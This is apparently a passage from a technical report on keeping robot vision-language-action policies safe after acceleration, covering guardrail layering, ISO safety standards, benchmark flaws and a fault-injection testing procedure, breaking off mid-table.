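- Training the model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour, but nothing stops a dangerous action if the training fails.
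- Physical safety filters prevent collisions but can't recognise that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation.
- Checks on the robot's plan can recognise such hazards, but they can't guarantee safe movement, and language models used as judges can hallucinate.
- Methods that learn people's preferences make robots easier to work with, but they can't enforce a limit when they misjudge what someone wants.

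The proposed alternative combines several monitors with two gates. A decision gate rejects unsuitable plans or asks the user to clarify, and an action gate corrects or blocks commands before they reach the motors. The guardrail should not share parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and should share as little training data as possible. Each part should have its own task, so that engineers can test and replace it without retraining the rest.

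The argument against relying on training alone is convincing, because a trained model can still fail on an unfamiliar scene. The case for keeping every safeguard outside the model is weaker. Kim and colleagues allow monitors to read internal representations that the model explicitly exposes, and a hidden state exported from a compiled engine seems to qualify. They also accept that a guardrail built on another large model may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, because the two may share training data. Such a guardrail can also be slow, so they suggest that the action gate act more cautiously until the decision gate finishes. The paper supports its design with examples and reasoning, so it does not show how many accidents the design would prevent.

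### What the standards require

According to ISO (2023), the safety-related parts covered by ISO 13849-1 can be separate from the machine's control system or an integral part of it, so the standard doesn't require safeguards to run separately. It grades the reliability of these parts in performance levels from a to e. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Testing alone could hardly prove such a low rate. For 95% confidence, an engineer would need about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years on one robot. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from component data and follow strict development rules to prevent software errors. Neither method works well for a neural network that fails to detect a person's hand, because the hardware may be working properly and the code may run exactly as written. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023)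 notes that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for AI. Designers may still use AI in safety-related parts, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland, but they need to look elsewhere for rules on doing so.

The 2023 edition requires a specification for each safety function that includes the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the permitted response time and what happens if the power fails. For the workbench, the trigger might be a hand within a set distance, the reaction a stop within 300 ms, and the response to a power failure a brake that holds the arm still. An optimisation that lengthened the response time to 350 ms would violate this specification even if the arm still stopped every time.

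Bömer and colleagues, writing about the 2015 edition, advise developers to analyse the possible effects of a change to safety software before making it, and then decide which tests to repeat. They give a slower reaction as an example of an unacceptable effect. For levels c and d, they also call for measures that stop other software from interfering with safety functions.

These rules give separation a practical advantage. If a learned filter shares a compiled engine with the policy, every new engine changes the safety software. Running the filter separately avoids this, so the engineer can concentrate on showing that its inputs, response time and assumptions still hold.

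For industrial robots, ISO 10218-2:2025 gives default levels for individual functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d for a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger, and level c for an emergency stop. A reduced-speed function, which must limit the robot to 250 mm/s, is also level d. A designer can choose another level after a more extensive risk assessment. Since September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard have been presumed to meet the requirements it covers in the EU's Machinery Directive.

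### Safety hardware and a layered design

NVIDIA's Thor chip is an example of separation inside one computer. A June 2026 NVIDIA brief describes its Functional Safety Island, a redundant set of processors with its own memory, power rail and clocks. A safety microcontroller on the circuit board, outside the chip, also monitors faults and can trigger a response. NVIDIA describes the chip's protection against random hardware failures as compatible with up to safety integrity level (SIL) 2, and the island's with up to SIL 3. The SIL scale comes from the standard IEC 61508 and serves a similar purpose to performance levels.

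According to a reply in *Request for TA1090SA-A1 NDA and datasheet & Functional Safety documents*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, Jetson Thor does not support functional safety. The reply recommends IGX Thor, the industrial version, instead. The speedups of π0.5 and GR00T described earlier were achieved on Jetson Thor, so a team that uses the same computer around people would need a separate safety controller.

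Isolated hardware can still act on unreliable information. In a post about its Halos safety system, NVIDIA describes an autonomous forklift whose own sensors mistake the walls of a trailer for obstacles. An AI system uses warehouse cameras to track people. If it finds nobody in the loading area, a program on the safety island switches off the forklift's own protection until a worker enters.

If an optimised version of the camera model missed that worker, the island would apply its rules correctly and still leave the protection off. NVIDIA includes a monitor for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images, and the system discards events that arrive too late. These measures help, but the camera model remains part of the safety function, so engineers have to revalidate it after every optimisation.

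A more cautious design lets learned safeguards add restrictions but never remove them:

| Layer | Where it runs | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified stop function | A separate safety controller | A safety-rated distance sensor and joint speeds | Limit the speed or stop the arm |
| Geometric filter | The main computer's CPU | Proposed actions and object positions | Correct or reject an action |
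| Learned safeguards | Beside the policy | Images, attention, hidden states and confidence | Request more distance, a lower speed or a safe recovery movement |

With this arrangement, the certified stop function remains in place even if a learned safeguard fails to raise an alarm. The safety controller can also require regular messages from the learned safeguards and slow the arm if the messages stop. If a detector were lost during compilation, the robot would then become visibly slower, giving its developers a reason to investigate. Each message should carry a counter like the one suggested for hidden states, to expose a detector whose input has frozen.

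### A person enters the robot's path

If a technician reaches in front of the moving arm, the certified stop function offers the best protection. It uses only the person's position and the arm's speed, so compiling or quantising the policy doesn't affect it. The policy's own signals are less useful here because a monitor like *VLA-Corrector* takes about 400 ms to cancel old actions, which is too slow.

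Knowledge of the scene matters more when the robot is carrying something dangerous. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot moving a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its gripper. Their design instead increases the minimum distance from 0.3 to 1.0 m, slows the arm and sends it somewhere further away. It stops this plan only if the action gate can't maintain the distance.

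The distances are illustrative, but the larger one is much more realistic. In the earlier example, the robot took 380 ms to detect a person and stop. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 61 cm in that time, so 30 cm would be too little. A learned safeguard can recognise the hot pan and request the extra distance, a geometric filter can enforce it, and the certified stop function remains available. If quantisation made the learned safeguard miss the pan, the robot would fall back to the ordinary distance, so that distance has to be large enough to prevent a collision.

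### Water above a powered device

Suppose a robot watering a plant is about to tilt its jug over a power strip. Nobody is nearby, the arm is moving slowly and every joint is within its limits. A distance sensor would give the same reading for the power strip as for a plant pot in the same place, so the certified stop function would not react.

To recognise the danger, a safeguard has to identify the water and the device and connect the two. The policy's hidden states might look unusual, but they might look normal if the policy has mistaken the power strip for part of the plant stand. A second vision-language model could check the plan before the jug tilts. Even a half-second check would be fast enough, because no water flows until the jug tilts. The second model might make the same mistake as the policy, so the engineer should test both on the same scenes, including some in which leaves partly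 hide the power strip.

An ordinary stop during pouring can make matters worse, because an arm that freezes with the jug tilted will keep pouring. The fallback controller should turn the jug upright before stopping the arm. A power failure is harder to handle, since brakes would hold the jug tilted. The designer may need backup power to turn the jug upright, or a jug that closes by itself.

The industrial standard, ISO 10218-1, is of little direct use if this robot works in a home, because it excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). The manufacturer would have to identify hazards such as spilled water in its own risk assessment.

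Once a large model has identified the power strip, a geometric filter can block any action that would tilt the jug more than a few degrees above it. The filter can check every action quickly without the robot running the model in every control period, as long as something tracks the power strip if it moves. Quantising the model could still make it fail to recognise the power strip, so the engineer would need to repeat the recognition tests, but the rule that keeps the jug upright would stay the same.

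## What current acceleration benchmarks measure

An engineer who has quantised the model that recognises the power strip needs to know whether the model still recognises it. Published evaluations of faster policies rarely test anything of this kind. Most report the speedup and the task success rate. A few recent ones also measure how smoothly the robot moves, how well it copes with moving objects or how often it breaks safety rules.

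### Speedup and success rate

According to Chen and colleagues, researchers usually report the speedup and then show on a standard simulated benchmark that task success has not dropped. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*. Their method DP-Cache computes only some of the denoising steps in full and reuses earlier results for the others. Combined with a second method, which runs the vision-language part and the action generator at overlapping times, it makes policies up to 2.9 times faster on GPUs and 6 times faster on small AI accelerators, with what they call marginal losses in success.

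Zhou and colleagues also keep a leaderboard that compares processors by cost, energy and time. In one table, the policy π0 has the same average success rate on LIBERO, 86.0, on all five processors because they assume that hardware doesn't affect it at equal precision. Yet one call to π0 takes 102 ms on an RTX 4090 and 921 ms on a Jetson Orin. The delay hardly matters in LIBERO, where the scene stands still while the model computes. At the workbench, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would cover 5 cm during the shorter call and 46 cm during the longer one.

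In their hardware benchmark, Xu and colleagues compared actions instead of success rates. Cosine similarity to the 16-bit actions stayed at 0.998 or higher with 8-bit weights and at 0.93 or higher with 4-bit weights. By the formula used earlier for GR00T, a cosine of 0.93 permits a relative error of about 37%. They timed each model by running it repeatedly on one ordinary LIBERO observation, which contains nothing for a safety filter or failure detector to react to.

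A steady success rate can hide many changed outcomes, so *PruneCheck* (Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues, 2026) starts the original and pruned models from identical initial states and compares them run by run. Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Choosing those parts by a common score that is calculated without running the policy cut success from 100% to 0% on one set of tasks. Using paired tests, the team reduced 24 internal connections to one, and the released model succeeded in 91.8% of 500 episodes, compared with 93.0% before pruning. The tests took 6 to 9 GPU-hours per model, so pairing is practical, and it would work equally well for comparing safeguard verdicts.

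*ElegantVLA* (2026), another acceleration method that reuses earlier computation, leaves safety to whoever deploys the robot. The paper says that real-world use still requires the task validation, safety checks and fallback execution that the original policy needed. Leaving these to the deployer is reasonable only if they still work on the faster policy.

### When the success rate is wrong

Some accelerated policies score higher than the originals they approximate. Chen and colleagues, who include developers of DP-Cache, investigated these gains in seven simulated benchmarks and found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations. Nine of the bugs were mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the success check. Another six gave the robot a wrong instruction or an invalid starting scene, and the remaining seven made it impossible to repeat a test fairly.

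In a task called Put Bottles Dustbin, the robot must pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. In one run, π0.5 accelerated with DP-Cache knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the run counted as a success because the bottle rolled into the area that the program checked. Chen and colleagues then added a condition that the gripper must have been above that area during the 250 ms before the bottle entered it. The accelerated policy's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%. The original's two-point lead could easily be due to chance, but the six-point drop suggests that about a fifth of the accelerated policy's successes were false.

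False successes would also distort tests of a failure detector. An alarm as the bottle fell off the table would be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a false alarm. An engineer who then raised the threshold to reduce such alarms would make the detector worse. Place Shoe had false failures instead. Its program rejected shoes that pointed right, although the instruction didn't mention direction, so a detector that rightly stayed silent in those runs would have seemed to miss failures. After Chen and colleagues corrected the program, success rose from 65% to 74% for the original policy and from 68% to 69% for a faster DP-Cache version.

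Unrealistic physics is one limitation of current benchmarks. In a task with a fan that weighed only 10 g, the faster DP-Cache version succeeded in 61% of runs and the original in 40%. At a realistic 600 g, the rates fell to 33% and 38%, because a weak grasp at the edge no longer held the fan. A slip detector tested with the 10 g fan would have had far fewer slips to detect.

Some changes in ranking are unimportant. In LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO, a bug gave policies outdated instructions, such as telling them to turn a stove on when the success check required it to be off. Bug fixes raised the original policy's success on one set of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first. But the three accelerated versions scored between 52.2% and 52.8% after the fixes, so all four were practically equal.

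Bugs that prevent fair repetition may be the most serious for safeguards, since two verdicts are comparable only if both versions face the same scene. In RoboTwin, the same random seed could produce different instructions, and the position of clutter depended on how many episodes had already run. Using version 3.3.2 of the physics simulator MuJoCo instead of 3.8.1 changed the camera images enough to raise π0.5's success at picking up a bowl from 62% to 88%. An engineer who updated the simulator and the policy together could attribute a loss of that size to the wrong update. Fixed recorded inputs, as in *vla.cpp*, avoid this problem but can't show how a whole run would end.

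Chen and colleagues recommend matching the success check to the instruction, inspecting the task the policy actually receives, giving both versions identical starting conditions, and reporting jitter and completion time as well as success. They do not discuss testing safeguards, but any such test would also need identical starting conditions.

### How the robot moves

Two policies with the same success rate can move very differently. *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency* (Li, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) measures completion time, the distances travelled by the gripper and the joints, the average change between consecutive commands, and jerk. It uses these measures because a robot's motors can draw as much power as its computer, so a smaller model doesn't save energy if it makes the arm move further.

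The table shows the average effect of rounding the weights of three models across four sets of LIBERO tasks. MolmoAct is a VLA model that generates its actions as tokens.

| Model | Weights | Success (points) | Completion time | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 8-bit | +0.7 | −0.2% | +0.4% |
| π0 | 4-bit | −1.8 | +2.8% | +19.5% |
| π0.5 | 8-bit | 0.0 | +0.3% | −3.4% |
| π0.5 | 4-bit | +0.8 | −0.7% | +3.5% |
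| MolmoAct | 8-bit | +1.9 | +0.9% | +0.8% |
| MolmoAct | 4-bit | +2.3 | +0.7% | +14.1% |

At 8 bits, the movements barely changed. At 4 bits, jerk rose clearly in two of the three models, even though MolmoAct's success rate also rose. The jerk measure averages squared values, so the 19.5% increase for π0 corresponds to typical jerk about 9% higher (√1.195 ≈ 1.09). This modest change could still matter for a jerk alarm. Li and colleagues simulated the quantisation by rounding the weights and converting them back to the original format, so they did not measure speedup or test a real low-bit engine.

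Pruning had larger effects in some cases. Removing the smallest 10% of π0's weights lowered success by 2.7 points, lengthened the gripper's path by 5.6% and raised jerk by 11%. On the harder Bridge benchmark, removing only 5% lengthened the path by 46.2% and completion time by 13.6%, while success fell by 0.2 points. A longer path gives the gripper more chances to pass close to the technician's hand. Discarding image information raised jerk even more. On one set of tasks, π0.5's jerk roughly doubled when 12% of the image tokens were removed and nearly quadrupled when 78% were removed.

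All these motion figures leave out failed runs. For a measurement mᵢ in run i, Li and colleagues report

average = Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the original policy completes ten runs, nine with a jerk of 100 and a difficult one with 300, for an average of 120. If the optimised policy moves identically in the nine easy runs but fails the difficult one, its average is 100. It would appear 17% smoother, however violently the arm moved in the failed run.

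Averaging only successful runs makes sense for comparing the energy needed to finish a task, but it excludes the most informative runs for testing safeguards, because confidence should fall and a failure flag should appear when a run fails. Failed runs are also more often dangerous. Across 18,000 simulated episodes in *SafeVLA-Bench*, 58% of them broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful runs.

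### Unsafe runs

*SafeVLA-Bench* checks recorded runs against eight kinds of safety rule. Three limit contact forces to 200 N. Four others limit the movement of bystander objects (5 mm), the tilt of a carried object (15°), downward slipping in the gripper (2 cm) and joint torque (87 N·m). The last forbids the arm from touching itself. The benchmark applies a rule only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle if the task is to put it in a wine rack.

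Its main measure is the success-but-unsafe rate, the share of all runs that complete the task but break at least one rule. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the policy with the highest success rate, 81.9%, was successful but unsafe in 37.7% of runs, which is nearly half of its successes. This measure can be misleading when comparing optimised policies, because it also falls when a policy succeeds less often. If quantisation cut success from 90% to 60% and a fifth of successes were still unsafe, the rate would fall from 18% to 12%. Dividing the rate by the success rate corrects for this by giving the share of successes that were unsafe.

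A second measure gives the severity of the worst violation. For contact force it is

severity = min(1, (force − 200 N) / 200 N)

for any force above the limit. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and anything from 400 N upwards scores 1. In LIBERO runs that broke a force limit, the longest violation typically lasted only one control step, with little warning beforehand. A filter that checked only every fourth action could easily miss a contact that short.

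*SafeVLA-Bench* tests 24 released policies in simulated scenes without people, and doesn't compare any policy with an optimised version of itself. An engineer could apply the benchmark's rules to an optimised policy, since checking them requires only recorded data. But a run without violations doesn't show whether the safety filter blocked a dangerous action or the policy never proposed one.

Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) do compare the safety of original and compressed policies in *Don't Run with Scissors*. They removed half of the weights with two common pruning methods and counted episodes with collisions or other hazards. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 85.2% to zero, and its share of unsafe episodes rose from 33.4% to between 46.4% and 51.6%. The success rate of NaVILA, a model that guides legged robots through buildings, fell from 43.0% to zero, and its share of unsafe episodes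 rose from 23% to as much as 100%.

Averaged over two manipulation models, adding a small correction to each pruned layer to restore part of what pruning had removed raised success from 3.6% to only 40.4%, but brought unsafe episodes to within 1.5 percentage points of the original models. Success rate alone therefore doesn't show how safe a policy is. The study is direct evidence that compression can make a policy itself more dangerous, but it measures outcomes, so it doesn't show how a filter or fallback controller would respond to the compressed model.

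### Delay and moving targets

Wen and colleagues measured how delay affects success by adding 0 to 250 ms to each inference call of three unmodified policies. They tested four tasks with moving targets and ran 200 episodes for each combination. They tried making the robot wait for each chunk, as well as two kinds of asynchronous execution. A "lazy" schedule times the next call to finish just as the current actions run out, and a "continuous" one starts it as soon as the previous call ends.

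With a 200 ms delay, switching from waiting to the lazy schedule raised π0.5's success rate at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. GR00T N1.7's rate rose only from 30% to 32%, so a schedule that helps one policy may do little for another.

Wen and colleagues found that delay affects success much as a faster target would. They multiply the target's speed by

λ = 1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + b(I/H)

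where s is the average age of the observations, s₀ is that age without delay, I is the number of control periods the robot waits per chunk, and H is the number of actions it executes. The constants a and b describe how sensitive a policy is to old observations and to pauses. For π0.5 placing a bowl on a moving plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. With five actions per chunk and a 100 ms delay, s₀ is two periods, s is four and I is two, so λ is about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.10 m/s is then about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s without delay. For π0.5, the predictions had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points.

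The formula helps engineers choose a schedule, but it accounts only for task success. For a Jetson Thor, it selects the continuous schedule, which leaves the least free time for a safety filter on the same GPU. On a faster shared server limited to five calls a second, the best schedule achieved 82.0% success, compared with 84.5% on the Thor, so leaving some capacity for safeguards may reduce success only slightly.

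The benchmark imitates a change in speed by adding or removing delay. It does not test safeguards or optimised models, so it does not capture the numerical errors, missing outputs or altered thresholds that can come with optimisation.

### Three tracks for testing acceleration

*Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* gives the most detailed plan for a broader benchmark. An embodied operator is a complete functional module, such as a hand tracker or a policy together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The white paper assigns each optimisation to one of three tracks.

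| Track | Purpose or typical optimisations | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preserving | Caching, memory management, scheduling, less input and output | Identical outputs or equivalent task results |
| Approximate output | Quantisation, conversion to TensorRT, other approximations | Differences in outputs and changes in task accuracy |
| Deployment | Use as a stable part of a real system | Total delay, resource use, portability, fault recovery and effects on later tasks |

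Every test needs an Operator Card and a Run Manifest. The Operator Card describes the module, including its inputs and outputs, model version, supported software and known failure modes. The Run Manifest describes the test, including its scenarios, hardware, software versions, random seed, numerical precision and caching. Developers must also report median, P95 and P99 delays, and separate the first call from later ones.

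The card could show that a safeguard has been lost. In the white paper's hand-tracker example, the required outputs include confidence values and failure flags, so an engine that returned only hand positions would visibly break the specification. The white paper gives no equivalent example for a robot policy. Neither record has an entry for the safety filter's version, its threshold or the fallback controller.

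The choice of track can also hide a problem. Scheduling belongs to the correctness-preserving track, but a longer action queue can delay the response to a stalled policy without changing any action. Reducing input and output might mean writing fewer log entries. Under the approximate-output track, developers report much the same things as GR00T's verification, and a safeguard can fail even when those results look good.

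The white paper's rule that no dimension may worsen beyond a preset tolerance is stricter than the usual protocol, because a gain in speed can't make up for a large loss elsewhere. But the rule protects only what is measured, and the white paper's table of dimensions lists correctness, efficiency, resource use, stability, portability and task utility. Removing a 30 ms safety filter would improve efficiency and might leave the measured values of the other five unchanged or better. The white paper also calls for reports on safety behaviour and, for VLA models, the rate of unsafe actions, but it sets no tolerance for either.

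The proposed stress tests come closer to testing safeguards. They include missing camera frames, wrong timestamps and intermittent detection failures, which resemble fault injection, but they do not specify how the robot must respond. If a camera frame disappears, a module that continues with a plausible guess might score well for robustness, even if the robot should have raised a failure flag and stopped.

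The white paper names all five safeguards and offers a sensible framework for testing them, but it doesn't specify a complete test for any of them. Fault recovery comes closest, because developers have to report recovery time and failure rate under stress, but a fast recovery doesn't prove that the arm stopped in time.

### MLPerf and RobotPerf

MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark that compares how fast different hardware runs AI models. For version 6.0, from April 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* lists new data-centre tests for a language model, a recommendation system, a vision-language model and a video generator. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* also reports a more demanding interactive test of the language model DeepSeek-R1. The new test for smaller devices uses YOLOv11, an object detector.

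None of these additions is a robot policy. A safety filter could use a detector like YOLOv11 to find the technician's hand, but testing the detector alone doesn't show whether the arm stops when detection fails. So MLPerf appears to cover none of the five safeguards.

RobotPerf is more relevant because it compares how different hardware runs connected robot programs. If one of those programs were a safety filter, the benchmark could show that it had become slower. But RobotPerf focuses on computing performance and doesn't appear to require a check that the filter still makes the same decisions.

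### Coverage of the five safeguards

In the table, "no" means that the benchmark or study does not test whether the safeguard works. The entries for MLPerf and RobotPerf are less certain than the others because they are based on the published descriptions above, not on a review of the complete rules.

| Benchmark or study | Compares original and optimised policies | Safety filter | Confidence estimate | Failure flag | Log | Fallback controller |
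|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tran Thanh and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, with simulated quantisation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | No, counts unsafe episodes | No | No | No | No |
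| Wen and colleagues | No, adds delay | No | No | No | No | No |
| *SafeVLA-Bench* | No | No, counts rule violations | No | No | No | No |
| *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* | Proposed | Named, no test | Listed as an output for one module | Listed as an output for one module | Named, no test | Partly, through fault recovery |
| MLPerf Inference v6.0 | No robot policy among the new tests | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
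| RobotPerf | Compares hardware | Apparently speed only | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |

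## How to test safeguards before and after optimisation

The procedure below tests all five safeguards by combining published methods. It is not an adopted standard, and nobody appears to have run all of it on a robot.

1. List every safeguard, the inputs it reads and the limits it must meet.
2. Replay the same recorded inputs through both versions and compare the verdicts.
3. Run both versions through whole tasks from the same starting conditions.
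4. Inject faults that should trigger the safeguards.
5. Repeat the trials while the robot's computer is fully loaded.
6. Reset thresholds that no longer fit, and repeat the tests on fresh data.

The engineer should write down the pass criteria before seeing any results. In *Act on the Low Frequencies*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot needs the fine detail in each action chunk or only the overall motion. They fixed their statistical test and a tolerance of two percentage points before the first episode of that experiment. Someone who chooses the tolerance afterwards can nearly always find one that the new version meets.

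### Inputs and measures

For the workbench filter, the list would include the proposed action, the position of the technician's hand and the time of the camera image. It would also include how quickly the filter must respond and what it must do if an input is missing. Sometimes writing the list is enough to reveal a problem, such as a failure detector that needs hidden states the new engine no longer returns.

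Each safeguard needs its own measures.

| Safeguard | Measures |
|---|---|
| Safety filter | Violations that still occur, and the share of actions the filter changes |
| Confidence estimate | Calibration error, AUROC, and coverage at the chosen threshold |
| Failure flag | Missed failures, false alarms and warning time |
| Log | Share of records lost, and share of incidents that someone can reconstruct |
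| Fallback controller | Time from fault to safe state, and share of faults after which the robot reaches that state |

Counting violations of a safety rule can't reveal damage from optimisation if almost every normal run already breaks the rule. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) used *SPECOLA*, a tool that checks safety rules at every simulated step, to apply a contact limit of 140 N to a task that involved turning on a stove. π0.5 succeeded in all 50 runs but broke the limit in 47 of them, each time while a finger pressed the stove's button. Only 12 runs broke a second rule, which allowed up to 280 N if the force fell below 140 N within half a second.

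The engineer also has to decide when one incident ends and another begins. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026), a fault-injection tool for simulated robots, checks contacts 240 times a second, so half a second of excessive force would produce 120 violations. It counts these as one incident, which ends only after 15 consecutive checks without a violation. Without this grouping, checking more often after optimisation would make the robot look more dangerous.

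Warning time can also mislead. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines detection time as the moment a monitor's score first crosses its threshold, and averages it only over failed runs in which an alarm sounded. Suppose a detector raises the alarm after 2 seconds in five failed runs and after 8 seconds in five others, for an average of 5 seconds. If optimisation silences the five late alarms, the average improves to 2 seconds even though the detector now misses half the failures. The engineer should therefore report missed failures alongside warning time, and measure the time between the alarm and the bowl falling. Wan and colleagues likewise recommend reporting each type of error separately, with the number of labelled runs used to measure it.

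### Replaying recorded inputs

The engineer first runs the original model twice on identical inputs, including the starting noise, to measure how often safeguard decisions change without optimisation. The optimised model then runs on the same inputs, and the engineer compares its safeguard decisions with the original's. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), changing only the inference engine flipped about 155 of roughly 31,000 decisions by a 27-billion-parameter model. Using a 4-bit version of the model flipped 1,000, with no measurable change in accuracy.

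Most ordinary frames are a poor test because the gripper is nowhere near the hand, so the original and optimised versions easily agree. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) chose harder inputs for image classifiers before converting any model, taking the 200 images for which the original's two most likely answers were closest in probability. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed its answer on 51 of these images, compared with 10 of 200 random ones. The selected images exposed all 40 converted vision models that changed at least 0.5% of their decisions on a much larger test set. Random images exposed 38, so the main advantage of the selected images is that a test of the same size reveals more changes.

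*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) supports this choice, though it tested a different kind of model, one that scores language models' answers. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 89% of changed decisions were close calls. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) separately reports the share of decisions that change near a classifier's boundary, a measure that would also suit a learned safety filter. At the workbench, the close calls would be frames where the gripper is about 20 cm from the hand or confidence is just above the threshold.

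The replay should also include obvious cases, such as a hand directly in the arm's path. When conversion had badly damaged a model in Rane's tests, the closeness of a decision was a weaker guide to whether it changed. A filter that has lost its input could fail on obvious cases as easily as on borderline ones.

Every new engine needs its own replay. Rane quantised the same model to 8 bits twice, using different calibration images, and the two versions disagreed on 3.44% of test images, almost as many as the 4.07% on which one of them disagreed with the original model.

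### Matched trials of whole tasks

Whole-task trials show what happens after the two versions begin to move differently. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *When One Step Is Enough*, which tests whether policies that normally refine their actions in several denoising steps can manage with one. In simulation, they ran 2,000 LIBERO trials per version, using the same seeds for both. On a physical arm, they ran the versions in pairs with the same starting noise, and the operator did not know which version was running.

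Two versions counted as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in success lay within three percentage points of zero. In simulation, 23 of 36 comparisons met this standard. On the physical arm, 100 trials per task were too few to show whether the versions were equivalent. With π0.5, average success over four tasks barely changed (79.0% with the usual ten steps and 78.5% with one), but success at closing an oven fell from 87% to 74%. Safeguard results should likewise be reported separately for each task and type of fault.

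In another test, where the robot could avoid obstacles in 24 valid ways, π0.5 used 19 of them when it generated actions in several steps but only 8 when it used one step, although its success rate was similar. A safety filter would therefore receive a different set of movements. The engineer should also include runs that have already gone slightly wrong. According to *QVLA* (2026), some quantised policies hesitate or oscillate after a missed grasp, while the full-precision policy typically makes a reasonable fallback motion.

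*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that could run such trials. Before the robot carries out each action, a series of guards can change the action, or reject it and end the trial. One common guard keeps commands within the robot's operating limits, and another limits how far the robot can move in a single action. An engineer could add the workbench filter as a guard and use it unchanged with both versions of the policy.

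Each trial record contains the configuration, observations, action chunks and the reason the trial ended. The published list does not mention timing or the guards' decisions. An engineer would have to add both, along with the action the robot actually executed, to find out whether a guard intervened and how long it took. Leet and colleagues used the software to test how well language models control a robot and whether they refuse dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. They did not compare original and optimised policies or test whether the guards still worked.

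### Why ordinary runs are not enough

Suppose a policy succeeds in 96.8% of 2,000 LIBERO episodes. The other 64 episodes are the only ones that can show whether its failure detector misses failures. If the detector catches all 64, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.6%

where n is the number of failures. The detector could therefore be missing about one failure in 22, despite a perfect score in a large test.

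| Failures tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of failures takes 299 failures with no misses, or 473 with one. A robot that succeeds in 96.8% of episodes would need more than 9,300 episodes to produce 299 failures, and a better policy would need more. Physical tests are usually far smaller. Lee and Har, for example, evaluated their detector on 20 failed runs of a real arm.

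Running more LIBERO episodes would produce more failures such as dropped bowls, but none would include a frozen camera or a person's hand. The two versions also tend to fail in different episodes, so the engineer can't compare their alarms on the same failures. Injecting faults solves both problems, because the engineer can choose the faults and test each version on the same 300 at the same points in the task.

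### Choosing the faults

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani et al., 2026) introduces FailBench, a simulator with a useful starting list of faults to test. The list covers the motors, sensors, gripper and power supply, and includes faults such as a locked joint, a drifting sensor, a delayed command or a weak grip. Some faults begin instantly and others develop gradually. The version described in the paper supports only some of these, including joint shutdown, sensor noise and gripper failure.

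FailBench measures the contacts and forces that follow a fault to show how much harm the fault could do. It does not test whether a safeguard detects the fault or whether a fallback controller takes over. The paper's experiment covers only dropped objects. The paper's list of faults omits the software faults that optimisation is most likely to cause, so an engineer would have to add them and specify the required response to each.

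| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| A hand moves into the arm's path | The filter slows or stops the arm before the distance limit |
| The camera repeats its last image | A failure flag appears and the fallback controller takes over |
| The hand detector does not run | The filter reports a missing input and does not treat the space as free |
| The policy stops while its action queue is full | The fallback controller takes over when the images behind the actions become too old |
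| The policy returns NaN or Inf | The robot rejects the chunk and raises a flag |
| A hidden state stops changing | The detector reports that its input is out of date |
| The disk stops accepting log entries | The robot counts the lost records and keeps its control timing |

Researchers have already injected faults like some of these into robot policies. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a safeguard that its developers tested with repeated camera images, patterns laid over the image and gradual drift in the actions. The safeguard holds the robot still once it detects evidence that the images are out of date.

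The engineer has to confirm that each fault occurred as requested. Joy requested sensor delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so all three delays were 0.5 seconds. An engineer who didn't check could conclude that the robot tolerates a delay of 1.5 seconds. The log should therefore record the fault as delivered and its start time.

Some disturbances don't require an alarm. Keller and colleagues found that mild image noise raised one of their uncertainty scores without an observed loss of success. For such disturbances, the test should count an alarm as correct only if the run fails. A frozen camera, however, requires an alarm even if the robot finishes the task. The test also needs runs without faults, or a detector that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score.

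### Comparing the verdicts in pairs

Suppose an engineer injects the same 300 faults into both versions and notes whether each raises an alarm.

| | Optimised: alarm | Optimised: no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: alarm | 279 | 9 | 288 |
| Reference: no alarm | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 288 | 12 | 300 |

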